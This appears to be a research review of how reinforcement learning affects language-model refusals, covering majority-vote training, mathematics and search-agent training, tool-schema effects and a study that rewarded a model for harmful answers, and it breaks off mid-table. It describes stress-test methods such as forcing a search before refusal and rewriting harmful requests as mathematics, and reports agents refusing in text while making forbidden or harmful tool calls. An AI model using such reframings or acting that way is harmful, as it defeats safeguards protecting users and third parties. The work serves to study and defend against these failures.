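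In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) measured how training on a whole batch of mathematics problems changes a model's output on each one. With batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change, and the rest came from the other problems in the batch. A wrong majority answer therefore does little damage if the mistake is peculiar to that problem, because unrelated mistakes cancel out, but mistakes shared by many problems add up. When they flipped 30% of the correct rewards at random, the direction of the overall update stayed the same, but flipping the same share by a common rule destroyed it.

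A model can give the same stock refusal to many different prompts. If that refusal wins the vote on some harmful prompts, the resulting updates all push in a similar direction, and they could make the model refuse other prompts that it used to answer. Harmful answers to different requests have less in common, so their updates should partly cancel. This would help explain both the fall from 74% to zero and the weaker effect on the harmful side. But nobody has measured this for refusals, and with the eight prompts per step that Khattar and colleagues used, each prompt's own votes would count for more.

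The initial majority answer doesn't always win, even on the prompt used for the vote. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained three models by majority vote on multiple-choice questions with ten options, and followed each question until one option reached a probability of 95%. Two of the models, Qwen 1.5B and Llama 1B, are also in the study of refusals. The outcome was settled early in training. If two options were nearly tied, a few lucky samples could put the second one ahead, and the reward then widened its lead. In the runs that continued for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 decided questions changed its answer again.

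In theory, when each option has its own adjustable score, the chance that an initially less likely option wins depends on the initial gap, measured in log-odds as for refusals, relative to the sampling noise. Larger training steps increase the noise and make such reversals more common. A prompt that the model initially refuses 55% of the time could easily end up mostly refused or mostly answered, while one it refuses 90% of the time would almost never end up mostly answered.

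Real models share their parameters among all the options. When training lowers the scores of the unpopular options, it also lowers the score of one of the two leaders if that leader is closely tied to them inside the network. The favorite can therefore lose even when its lead looked safe. Training on other questions has a similar effect. When Hwang and colleagues trained 64 questions together, the initial favorite won on 68% of them, compared with 83% without parameter sharing.

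The proof by He and colleagues that voting makes the initial majority certain assumes that the majority never changes, and these results show how often that assumption can fail. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, He and colleagues similarly found that most of the misleading rewards in mathematics come from responses with a medium level of agreement. For refusals, that level of agreement would occur on borderline prompts. So even when the reward directly favors the majority, a model's initial lean on a borderline prompt may make that outcome more likely without guaranteeing it, especially when the model trains on many other prompts at the same time.

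All of this evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

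## Training on mathematics and code alone

When Khattar and colleagues trained models by majority vote on mathematics alone, harmful-answer rates mostly changed by no more than a few points. Most mathematics training instead checks each answer against a known solution, and two studies of that kind of training disagree about its effect on refusals. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, conclude that it leaves safety intact. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, trained small models on arithmetic, and the refusal rate in one group fell by about 17 percentage points. Neither study reports refusal probabilities for individual prompts, so the sharpening prediction can only be compared with averages.

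### The theorem on safety drift

Cho and colleagues support their conclusion partly with a theorem. They treat a response as the result of two draws: the model first draws a *path*, a general course for the text to take, and then draws the words. On a given prompt, each path r has a probability of success, g(r), and a probability of being safe, s(r). By the standard result for a KL penalty of weight β, the best model multiplies each path's old probability by w(r) = exp(g(r)/β) and rescales. The probability of a safe response then changes by

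Cov(s, w) / E[w]

with the covariance and the average taken over the starting model's paths. The theorem gives the size of this expression as an upper limit on the change, but the proof shows that the two are equal.

Suppose a model refuses a prompt 40% of the time, refusing is the safe outcome, and only answers count as successes. With β = 1, w is 1 for refusals and 2.72 for answers. E[w] is then 2.03, and the covariance between refusal and w is −0.41. Dividing the covariance by E[w] gives the change in refusal probability, a drop of 20 points to 20%.

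Safety stays constant on a prompt if success and safety are statistically independent across paths, meaning that safe paths are exactly as likely to earn the reward as unsafe ones. Cho and colleagues expect this when the reward is zero outside the target task. A request for help with a burglary has no correct numerical answer, so every response would score zero and w would be constant. The formula for the new path probabilities then implies that nothing changes on that prompt, but Cho and colleagues measured large changes on harmful prompts.

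The mismatch occurs because the harmful prompts are not in the training data. The objective averages the reward and the penalty over training prompts, so its solution does not constrain responses to any other prompt. Any change in the responses to harmful prompts comes from the parameters that all prompts share, which the theorem leaves out.

Near-independence would not be enough either, because the penalty in these experiments was very weak, with β set to 0.0001 for the 7-billion-parameter models. If one path's success probability is only 0.001 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Cho and colleagues also prove a worst-case limit that doesn't require independence. It equals the square root of the χ² divergence between the new and old path distributions. If training moved all the probability onto paths that started with a combined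 10%, this limit would be 3, which doesn't constrain a quantity that can't change by more than 1.

### Six runs and one average

Cho and colleagues studied six Qwen2.5 models trained with reinforcement learning, three of which they trained themselves and three of which they downloaded. They tested each model and its starting model on 1,418 harmful prompts from five sets. BeaverTails, a broad collection, supplies 1,000 of the prompts, and the other four sets cover hate speech, physical safety, controversial topics and harmful questions. A classifier judged whether each response was harmful.

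The harmful-answer rate, pooled over all runs and prompts, fell by 3.2 percentage points. It rose by 24.8 percentage points for two models that had supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions instead.

The statistical test is one-sided, with a null hypothesis of no change and an alternative of more harm. The p-value for reinforcement learning is 1.000, so the pooled data contain no sign of a rise in harm, but this is not evidence that nothing changed. The 95% confidence interval, −0.041 to −0.023, excludes zero, so a two-sided test would have detected a fall.

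The separate runs differ considerably from the average. The table gives harmful-answer rates in percent, before and after training. The last column is calculated from the published rates, weighted by the number of prompts in each set.

| Starting model | Training | BeaverTails | All five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained-only | Mathematics, GRPO | 26.1 → 28.2 | 26.0 → 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mathematics, GRPO | 14.3 → 17.1 | 14.5 → 16.9 |
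| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Code, GRPO | 14.3 → 14.9 | 14.5 → 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Mathematics, GRPO | 9.9 → 15.7 | 9.8 → 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, GRPO | 62.6 → 52.6 | 59.8 → 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, REINFORCE++ | 62.6 → 38.0 | 59.8 → 39.4 |

Harmful answers became more common in all four runs that did not start from the mathematics model. Across all six runs, the rate of harmful answers fell by an average of about 3 points, which is the published figure, but without the two mathematics-model runs it rose by an average of 2.4 points. The claim that this training maintains safety therefore depends on a model that gave harmful answers most of the time before training, and few developers would release such a model as a chat assistant.

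Some of the rises are unconvincing. On BeaverTails, the increase is about 1.7 standard errors for the instruction-tuned 7B model and nearly four for the 32B model. There was only one run of each kind, so the smaller rises could be due to the random seed. The 32B result is the hardest to attribute to chance, but it comes almost entirely from BeaverTails. On the other four sets, that model's rate changed by at most 2.5 points, rising on some and falling on others.

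The fall from 62.6% to 38.0% may not mean that the model refused more often. A second scorer, which rates harmfulness from 0 to 4, gave the same model's BeaverTails responses an average of 2.90 before training and 2.76 after. If a quarter of the responses had changed from harmful answers to refusals, that average should have dropped much further. The yes-or-no classifier has instructions not to count vague or very short responses as harmful, so the percentage may have fallen because the answers became less usable. The model trained with REINFORCE++ (an alternative to GRPO) also scored 57.8% on a standard mathematics test, down from 63.6% before that training, which is consistent with a general loss of quality.

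The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is better supported. Supervised fine-tuning raised the instruction-tuned 32B model's harmful-answer rate over all five sets from 9.8% to 25.0% in one version and 44.1% in the other, compared with 13.8% after reinforcement learning. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) similarly reports that supervised training on mathematical reasoning made a 7B model much more willing to comply with harmful requests. But the 32B model learned very little from reinforcement learning. Its score on the same mathematics test went from 81.6% to 82.2%, while the fine-tuned versions reached 93.2% and 91.6%. Some of the difference in safety could therefore come from how much each method changed the model.

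None of the six runs looks like sharpening when judged by its average harmful-answer rate. The mathematics model's rate started above 50% and fell, and the other models' rates started below 50% and rose. If every prompt had the average rate, sharpening would have moved all six the other way. But prompts differ a great deal, so this doesn't rule out sharpening on individual prompts.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics can raise or lower the average rate of unsafe responses, depending on the test set. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) compared the pretrained-only version of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, with versions that had reinforcement learning on a single type of task. After training on mathematics, the share of unsafe responses fell from 39.0% to 35.1% on one set of harmful prompts and rose from 35.4% to 39.2% on another.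 After training on code, it fell to 25.7% on the first set. They took only one response per prompt, so these figures can't show for which prompts the chance of an unsafe response changed.

### Two matched models, two different losses

Lu and colleagues wanted to know whether models that behave alike before reinforcement learning also react alike to it. They began with a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had seen 49 billion tokens of pretraining text, early in its pretraining. From there they made copies and gave each another 500 million tokens, about 1% of what it had already seen:

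- the *web* copies read ordinary educational web pages;
- the *safety* copies read harmful scenarios with unsafe draft responses, followed by critiques and revisions.

All copies then went through the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals. Afterwards they scored nearly the same on tests of refusal, general ability and instruction following. Averaged over three test sets, the web copies refused 89.5% of harmful prompts and the safety copies refused 88.2%.

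The reinforcement learning task was to find the greatest common divisor of two integers between 1 and 1,000. Training used GRPO, with a reward for exact answers and a KL penalty for moving away from the instruction-tuned model. Accuracy rose from near zero to 59.4% in the web copies and 58.7% in the safety copies, and the two accuracy curves overlapped. But the refusal rate fell by 16.9 percentage points in the web copies and by 6.1 in the safety copies. These are averages over three random seeds, and the 10.8-point gap had a standard deviation of 1.0.

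A second task, a game called Countdown in which the model combines three or four small numbers to reach a target, gave a similar result. Both groups reached about 40% accuracy. The refusal rate fell by 18.2 points in the web copies and by 10.5 points in the safety copies.

Lu and colleagues measured refusals with greedy decoding, so a net loss of 16.9 points means that at least that share of prompts went from a greedy refusal to something else. Sharpening the decision can't explain this loss, because it doesn't change greedy verdicts. Text sharpening is an even worse explanation, since it tends to favor stock refusals.

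The losses were probably uneven across types of prompt. For GRPO, the only detail by test set is that the gap in Countdown was largest on the unsafe prompts from XSTest, which was built to catch exaggerated caution. A full breakdown is available for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two ready-made responses. After DPO on general helpfulness data, the web copies' refusal rate fell by 11.7 points on AdvBench, 33.0 on BeaverTails and 51.9 on the unsafe XSTest prompts. The safety copies' rate fell by 8.4, 27.8 and 35.7 points respectively.

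The starting average of 89.5% implies that the web copies refused at least 68% of those XSTest prompts before DPO. Afterwards they refused less than half. The prompts that changed most therefore came from a set that the model had mostly refused. A push toward answering would cause this change, but sharpening would not. DPO differs from GRPO in many ways, so the same prompts may not have changed in the arithmetic runs.

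### A reward that never pays for declining

Training a model on mathematics and code alone can make it less likely to refuse requests. One possible reason is that the training rewards correct answers, so if every problem has an answer, a response that declines to give one always scores zero.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) studied how training on mathematics alone affects a different kind of refusal. They trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems, then gave them questions that can't be answered, such as problems with a key number missing. They instructed the models to reply "I don't know" to such questions. Training reduced these replies by more than 80%, and afterwards each model gave them to at most 16% of the questions in each of three test sets.

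The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions, compared with 9% after ordinary training, even though all the added problems were mathematical. Rewarding a model for declining on one subject can therefore change how often it declines on another. A small mathematics model learned much less from the same mixture, so this transfer isn't guaranteed.

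The result suggests that a general push toward producing an answer explains the losses in the arithmetic runs more naturally than sharpening does. It doesn't show that mathematics training erodes safety refusals by the same mechanism, because refusing a harmful request has little to do with a missing number, and the models in this experiment had to produce one fixed phrase.

### Explaining the disagreement

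A difference in KL penalties seems to be a poor explanation. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Llama and Qwen chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on three tasks, with and without a KL penalty. They measured how much accuracy the models lost on other tasks, including two safety sets. The penalty made little difference, except in Llama models trained on instruction following.

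Chen and colleagues' results are also evidence against model size as the main cause. One of their tasks was Countdown, the game that lowered the web copies' refusals by 18.2 points. After training on it, a one-billion-parameter Llama model gained an average of 0.6 points on the five other tasks, two of which were safety sets. If the model had lost 18 points on both safety sets, it would have needed to gain an average of at least 12 points on the other three tasks to offset the loss. Gains that large are hard to believe, although the paper doesn't give the safety results separately.

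Model size may still matter somewhat. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, gave models of several sizes the same safety training, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics, and found that larger models kept more of their safety. But this was supervised fine-tuning, and in the runs by Cho and colleagues the 32B model worsened more than the 7B model.

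Another possible explanation is how far training moves the model. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that forgetting follows the KL divergence between the trained and starting models, measured on the new task. This would fit the contrast between the arithmetic runs, where accuracy rose by almost 60 points, and the instruction-tuned Qwen models, which hardly improved. But it doesn't fit all the results from Chen and colleagues, whose experiments included an 8B Llama model that gained 60.4 points on Countdown without any average loss elsewhere, and found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting.

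The studies also used different prompt formats. Cho and colleagues began every response with "Let's think step by step", both in their own training runs and in the safety tests. The phrase sits where a stock refusal would normally start, and it makes a harmful request look more like the training problems. Yet the changes in refusals seem to have been larger in the other study, which used an ordinary chat format, even though one would expect the phrase to make the effects of training carry over more strongly. When Cho and colleagues removed the phrase for one trained model, its harmfulness scores changed, so the format matters. But we can't tell how much of the disagreement it explains without testing the same model in both formats, before and after training.

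The choice of measure probably explains more. Lu and colleagues counted refusals by looking for stock phrases near the start of a response, while Cho and colleagues counted harmful answers. The phrase matching seems sound, since a trained classifier agreed with it on 97% to 99% of responses in a check on the DPO runs. But a small model with little pretraining may stop refusing without giving useful help, and when Lu and colleagues applied a harm classifier, they found at most a weak difference between the web and safety copies. So a model's refusal rate could fall by 17 points while its rate of harmful answers rises by 2 or 3 points.

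The remaining explanation, and the most interesting one for the sharpening question, is that some refusals are weaker than others. A greedy test records a refusal whether the model refuses a prompt 55% or 99% of the time. A push toward answering that lowers the log-odds of refusal by 1 would take the 55% prompt to 31% but the 99% prompt only to 97%, so the greedy result would change only for the first prompt. The web and safety copies could therefore have had equal greedy refusal rates before training but very different numbers of narrow refusals.

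Two other findings fit this idea without proving it. In one pair of runs, DPO changed the parameters of the web and safety copies by almost the same amount, so the safety copies did not keep their refusals by changing less. And when the experiment started from a model with 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, the gap between web and safety copies after DPO nearly disappeared. The web copies of that model still refused about 85% of harmful prompts after DPO, compared with 57% for the web copies of the early model. A fully pretrained model may favor refusing by a wider margin, so it can lose more of that margin before it starts to comply. Sampling each prompt many times before training would settle this, and would take little compute for a model this small.

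### When the average stays the same

An unchanged average can hide sharpening even when the model leans toward refusing nearly every prompt. Suppose a test set has 1,000 harmful prompts, in three groups:

| Prompts | Harmful-answer rate before | Harmful-answer rate after | Expected harmful answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0% | 0% | 0 → 0 |
| 150 | 20% | 12% | 30 → 18 |
| 50 | 60% | 84% | 30 → 42 |

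The overall refusal rate stays at 6% after training, although both borderline groups shifted further toward the response they already favored. Sharpening with an exponent of 2 and a moderate tilt toward answering would give almost exactly these figures. Entropy falls more slowly on prompts unlike the training data, so real changes after mathematics training would probably be smaller.

A paired comparison with one response per prompt wouldn't reveal the change. In this example, about 62 prompts would get a different verdict after training, 31 in each direction. Sampling the untrained model twice would produce more differences by chance alone, on about 72 prompts, 36 in each direction.

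Twenty responses per prompt to choose the prompts, and a separate twenty for each measurement, would be enough, because the 24-point rise on the 50 prompts would then have a standard error of about 2 points.

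## Training search agents on answer accuracy

A *search agent* is a language model that can send queries to a search engine and read the results before it answers. Developers often train these agents the way they train models on mathematics, by rewarding answers that match a known one. Yang, Padarha and colleagues trained several agents this way and tested them on harmful requests in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search is Unsafe* (2025), which they expanded in 2026 as *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*. The trained models refused about as strongly as before, but the queries they sent became more harmful, at least when they searched before they could refuse.

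### How the training works

The recipe follows *Search-R1* (2025), a standard method for training search agents. For each question:

1. The model writes some reasoning and, if it lacks a fact, a query.
2. The search engine returns three passages, and the software adds them to the text the model is working from.
3. The model reasons again and either searches again or gives a final answer.
4. A program scores the response, and the resulting update covers only the text that the model wrote, not the passages.

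In one example, the question was who won the 2018 presidential election in the country where a certain politician's party operates. The trained model searched for the politician, learned that the country was Mexico, and then searched for the winner.

Yang and colleagues trained the agents on about 400,000 factual questions from two public collections. The models were instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion, plus versions of the 7B and 3B models that had only been pretrained. The training algorithms were GRPO and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that compares each reward with a second network's estimate instead of a group average. The agents searched either a local copy of Wikipedia or the web. The researchers trained each combination once.

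The reward depends mainly on the answer, but also on the format:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, required format | 1.0 |
| Correct answer, wrong format | 0.8 |
| Wrong answer, required format, correct answer in the search results | 0.3 |
| Wrong answer, required format, correct answer not in the results | 0.2 |
| Wrong answer, wrong format | 0.1 |
| No answer, wrong format | 0 |

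The required format includes a search, so a model that already knows the answer still gets a higher reward if it searches first. With GRPO, the small differences at the bottom of the table can matter as much as the large ones. Suppose all five responses in a group are wrong, but three include a search in the required format and receive 0.2, while the other two don't and receive 0.1. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the advantages are +0.82 and −1.22, the same as if the rewards had been 1 and 0. The reward therefore favors searching, even on questions where searching doesn't help.

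### Refusals under ordinary prompting

The harmful requests were single sentences from public test sets. There were 299 at first and 1,170 in the expanded study. A judge model gave each response three scores:

- *refusal*, for how strongly the response declines;
- *answer safety*, for how harmless the response is;
- *search safety*, for how harmless each query is.

The judge used a scale from 1 to 5, with higher scores for safer behavior, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 100. A refusal score of 92.5 is therefore the average strength of the model's refusals, not the percentage of requests it refused. The table gives scores on the first 299 requests for models trained with PPO.

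| Model and search engine | Refusal, before → after training | Answer safety, before → after | Search safety, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, Wikipedia | 91.8 → 92.5 | 92.5 → 89.5 | 72.3 |
| Qwen 7B, web | 95.8 → 91.1 | 95.0 → 91.0 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3B, Wikipedia | 96.2 → 97.1 | 96.9 → 96.2 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3B, web | 98.8 → 97.2 | 97.2 → 96.2 | 37.5 |

Refusal scores stayed level after training with Wikipedia search and fell slightly after training with web search. The refusals evidently came from instruction tuning, because the versions without it scored only 38.5 (Qwen) and 31.0 (Llama) after the same training with Wikipedia search.

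Search safety is lower than the other two scores in every row. With web search, the trained Llama model had a refusal score of 97.2 and sent only 21 queries across all 299 harmful requests. Of those queries, 57.1% were harmful, or about 12. Qwen searched more often, usually after a refusal and often for something safe, such as the legal consequences of money laundering. About 23% of its web queries were harmful.

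The gap between refusal and search safety scores was wider in a larger model, Qwen 14B, which scored 94.5 on refusal and 22.8 on search safety after GRPO training with web search. The 32B model scored 96.0 on refusal and 51.0 on search safety, so the gap doesn't always grow with model size.

### Searching before refusing

Yang and colleagues then used a probe that made the model begin its response with a search, before it had a chance to refuse. In the trained Qwen model, search safety fell from 72.3 to as low as 22.7, a drop of 69%. The largest drop for Llama was about the same. (The figure of 82.4% in the abstract uses a different yardstick, the distance between the trained instruction-tuned model and the trained pretrained-only one.)

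These drops compare a trained model's scores with and without the probe. Measuring the effect of training also requires applying the probe to the untrained model. The table compares the two models using scores from separate experiments, so small differences mean little. The ranges cover the two most effective versions of the probe, both tested with Wikipedia search.

| Score | Trained, no probe | Untrained, with probe | Trained, with probe |
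|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, refusal | 92.5 | 75.3 | 71.8–76.7 |
| Qwen 7B, answer safety | 89.5 | 74.8 | 65.4–73.1 |
| Qwen 7B, search safety | 72.3 | 37.0 | 22.7–29.4 |
| Llama 3B, refusal | 97.1 | 79.2 | 74.0–79.3 |
| Llama 3B, answer safety | 96.2 | 78.1 | 70.9–73.2 |
| Llama 3B, search safety | 41.3 | 22.5 | 12.6–13.5 |

Most of the decline in safety comes from the probe, because even an untrained model refuses less and sends harmful queries when it has to search first. Training lowers search safety by roughly another 8 to 14 points and answer safety by a smaller amount, with little visible effect on refusal.

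*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) found that similar training increased harmful outputs without any probe. An untrained model with a search tool produced harmful outputs at up to twice the rate of the same model without one. After training on answer accuracy, the rate was up to three times as high. This need not conflict with flat refusal scores, because a low rate of harmful outputs can triple while an average score moves by only a few points. The studies also used different test prompts and judges.

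### A direction for harmful searches

To find out what had changed inside the models, Yang and colleagues examined their activations at the start of a query. For Qwen, they averaged the difference in activations between harmful requests with and without the probe and used the result as a direction, much as other researchers have done for refusal.

They tested the direction on the untrained Qwen model under the probe. Pushing the activations toward the safe end raised search safety from 36.1 to 64.5 and the number of safe queries from 78 to 158 out of 267. Many queries were now about the legal consequences or ethics of the act in question. Pushing the activations the other way lowered search safety to 29.8.

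This direction was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction. Pushing along the refusal direction also raised the score, to 66.5, but it did so by making the model put refusal phrases in its search queries. Choosing queries and refusing therefore seem to be largely separate inside the model, which would explain how training could change the queries without changing the refusals.

The models moved gradually toward the harmful end of the direction during training, and search safety was already worse after 50 steps.

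### Sharpening or a reward for searching

Sharpening could produce this pattern if it acts on each stage of a response. The most likely opening of a response to a harmful request is a refusal, and that opening survived training. Once a response begins with a search, the most likely query often repeats the request, since even the untrained Qwen model scored only 37 under the probe. Training would have made that query even more likely.

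The reward could also have caused this without any sharpening. A query that closely repeats a factual question often finds the answer, which earns the reward. A model that learns to write such queries for harmless questions would also write them for harmful ones whenever it searches.

The gradual movement along the direction fits both explanations, because many small updates would add up gradually in either case. The effect was larger with GRPO than with PPO, but the GRPO runs also allowed four rounds of search per question instead of two and used half the learning rate. The difference is therefore not clear evidence of sharpening, even though GRPO often causes entropy collapse. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* reports that when GRPO is used to train search agents, the likelihood of both correct and incorrect responses stagnates or falls, and that this decline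 reinforces itself until training collapses. Such a general decline does not look like sharpening, in which likely outputs become more likely.

The reward explanation seems the stronger of the two, because the reward explicitly favors searching and the direction may track more than harm. When the researchers later penalized movement toward the direction's harmful end, about 65% of the readings on harmless training questions initially fell on that side. Perhaps the direction partly reflects how directly the model pursues what the user asked for.

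One could test this on requests where the untrained model, made to search first, usually writes a safe query. Sharpening should make those safe queries more common, while a reward for repeating the question should make them rarer. Such requests probably exist, since 29% of the untrained Qwen model's queries under the probe were safe. But the test needs many samples per request, and Yang and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout. They argue that this makes each checkpoint's score exact instead of a noisy estimate, which is true for the greedy response, but it doesn't measure how likely other responses are. The steady refusal scores could therefore hide refusals that became less firm, and the borderline requests that would change first are rare in standard test sets.

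The probe makes every response begin with a search, so the most important missing number is how often a trained model does this on its own. The opening can strongly affect the rest of the response, as it does in some reasoning models. If training raised the share of search-first responses to a harmful request from 1% to 10%, the greedy scores would stay the same, but the chance that a user who asks ten times gets at least one such response would rise from 10% to 65%.

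### Penalizing the direction

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose making the direction part of the reward. Whenever the model in training begins a query, a frozen copy of the untrained model reads the text up to that point. If the frozen copy's activations lean toward the harmful end of the direction, the model in training loses reward in proportion to how far they lean. The training data can be harmless questions alone. A second version adds harmful requests to the data and gives a bonus when the activations lean toward the safe end.

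When training used only harmless data, the share of readings that triggered the penalty fell from about 65% in the first 25 steps to below 1% by step 50. After 200 steps, search safety under the probe was 39.7 for Qwen and 24.8 for Llama, slightly above the untrained models' 37.0 and 22.5. Refusal scores were below those of the untrained models, by 1.3 points for Qwen and 4.4 for Llama. The researchers report that accuracy on ordinary questions held up. The method adds one pass through the frozen model for each sequence.

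The penalty keeps training from making the models more vulnerable to the probe, but they remain about as vulnerable as they were before training. At a search safety score of 25 or 40, many queries are still harmful.

The remedy runs were also shorter than the main GRPO runs, at 200 steps instead of 1,005. They used 32 questions per step instead of 512 and gave the KL penalty ten times the weight. These settings would keep a model closer to its starting point even without the new penalty, so the new penalty's benefit can only be measured against a run with the same settings. It is also unclear whether the protection would last through a full-length run.

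Zhan and colleagues trained for safety more directly. They mixed harmful requests into the training data and used a judge model to score both the final answer and each search query, rewarding safe queries and penalizing unsafe ones. On a 7B model, this cut harmful outputs by about 90%, while accuracy on ordinary questions stayed close to that of an agent trained for accuracy alone. Harmful outputs fell well below the starting level, but the method requires harmful training requests and a reliable judge.

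### Refusing in text and refusing to act

A model can refuse a request in words and still search for the harmful material. When Yang and colleagues inserted a short refusal and then made the trained Qwen model search, its refusal score stayed at 92.5, no doubt helped by the inserted refusal, but its search safety score fell to 46.0 and its answer safety score to 70.9.

Models do this without search training too. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven open models a tool that fetches web pages and 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant page. The seven included the instruction-tuned Qwen 7B and Llama 3B models that Yang and colleagues started from. Qwen called the tool on 69.6% of the requests and Llama on 64.2%. Across all seven models, 33.6% of the calls came with a written refusal in the same turn. Supplying an address makes a call unusually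 easy, but six of the seven models still called the tool on 16% to 58% of requests when they had to come up with an address themselves.

Larger commercial models show the same split. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in simulated workplaces with tools that could reach protected data. All six sometimes made a forbidden tool call and then refused in their final message. In jailbreak trials where the instructions told the model to check that an action was authorized before taking it, this still happened 219 times, or in roughly 5% of trials.

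*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared matched requests with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. In four of the five models, the internal refusal signal was weaker with tools. Restoring it to its chat level prevented only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models. In the fifth, Gemma, it prevented 90%, almost always by stopping the model from calling any tool.

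A search agent can refuse a request in its text and still make the tool call, so one request can have two refusal probabilities. If a model tends to refuse in words but make the call anyway, sharpening would make both more likely. The model's behavior would become less safe, but a test that measures only written refusals would show an improvement.

Refusing in writing and avoiding harmful tool calls are connected, though. Nawal and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on written refusals to 80 harmful requests and on 80 ordinary examples, with no tool calls in either set. In three models, harmful calls fell by 20 to 62 percentage points while nearly all harmless calls remained. The other four lost many of their harmless calls or produced broken output.

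### The format of the tool description

A model can also refuse less because of how its instructions describe its tools, with no change to its parameters. *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on the same harmful requests both as a chatbot and as an agent with tools. The model refused 58% of them as a chatbot and 3% as an agent.

Researchers added the parts of the agent's instructions one at a time and measured how well the model's internal refusal signal separated harmful requests from harmless ones. The chatbot scored 0.927, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Adding a description of the agent's role or padding the prompt to the same length made almost no difference. Adding the tool specifications to a prompt that already had the role description and general instructions on tool use lowered the score to 0.740.

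The format of the specifications mattered more than their content. Developers usually describe tools in a *schema*, a nested, code-like listing of each function and its inputs. Rewriting the same information as plain text brought the score back up to 0.885, while keeping the schema but replacing its words with nonsense brought it only to 0.776. The researchers suggest that training on tool use teaches models to associate the schema with taking action. In a further test, subtracting the schema's average effect from the activations raised refusals from 5% to 47.5%, which is evidence that the schema helps cause the drop in refusals.

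The proposed fix is to describe the tools in plain text and have the model judge whether each request is safe. The model is shown the tool schema only if it judges the request safe. Across four models, the average refusal rate on harmful agent tasks rose from 23.8% to 70.6%. The same two-step check with the schema left in place reached 45.0%.

A developer could easily mistake an effect this large for damage from reinforcement learning. If they tested a chat model without tools and its search-trained successor with a tool schema, refusals could fall sharply even if training had changed nothing. Both tests have to use the same tool description in the same format. The prompts for the search agents that Yang and colleagues trained described the search engine in ordinary sentences, so a schema is unlikely to have caused their results.

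## Training that directly rewards compliance in one setting

The training that rewarded correct mathematics and successful search did not reward answering harmful requests, so any change in refusals was a side effect. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) deliberately rewarded gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, for answering harmful requests. They did this in a format where the model rarely answered such requests at first, so sharpening alone would have made these answers even rarer.

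### One request in two formats

The rewarded format looks like a mathematics exercise. A second language model rewrote each harmful request with variables, an objective and constraints, without changing what it asked for. The model being trained received both versions, and a judge scored each response from 0 to 1 for how fully it gave the user what they wanted. For plainly worded harmful requests, the researchers reversed the sign of the score, so a full answer earned −1.

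Each step of GRPO used 64 prompts, with 16 responses to each:

- 16 harmful requests, each in plain wording and as mathematics;
- 8 requests from a test of exaggerated caution, in both versions;
- 8 ordinary chat requests, in both versions.

The researchers measured the effect by giving the model 313 new harmful requests, three times each. A separate judge rated the harm in each response from 1 to 5, and a request counted as answered harmfully if its three ratings averaged at least 3.

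Before training, the model gave harmful answers to 8.1% of the requests written as mathematics and to none of the plain ones. The rate for the mathematical versions rose to 82% after 60 steps and 92% after 120, while the rate for plain requests barely changed.

If every request had the average rate of 8.1%, sharpening with an exponent of 2 would have lowered it to 0.8%. The result shows that the reward outweighed any sharpening, which may still have occurred. With a mild exponent of 1.2, a reward tilt of −0.5 is enough to lower the refusal rate of a prompt that starts at 92% refusals. A rare behavior can therefore become the usual one if training rewards it.

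We can learn less about sharpening from the plain requests, because the model already tended to refuse them and the penalty also favored refusal. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, rewarded Llama 3 8B for harmful answers to a similar set of requests, without such a penalty. The model initially refused to explain how to rob a bank at gunpoint, but after four rounds of training it gave a step-by-step plan. The models differ, but the comparison suggests that gpt-oss-20b kept refusing plain requests at least partly because the reward differed between the two formats.

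Formats that never appeared in training are a better test of how far the change spread. Harmful answers became somewhat more common when Khursheed and colleagues rewrote the test requests as programming tasks, but hardly increased when they turned the requests into story scenes or began them with "Hypothetically".

### The foothold

Khursheed and colleagues say the initial 8.1% gave training a *foothold*, meaning some harmful answers that the reward could reinforce. GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose answers all receive the same reward, so the model has to produce the rewarded behavior sometimes. The table shows how often it would do so in groups of 16 if every request had the same rate.

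| Chance that one response is a harmful answer | Chance of at least one in a group of 16 | Groups with at least one, per step |
|---|---|---|
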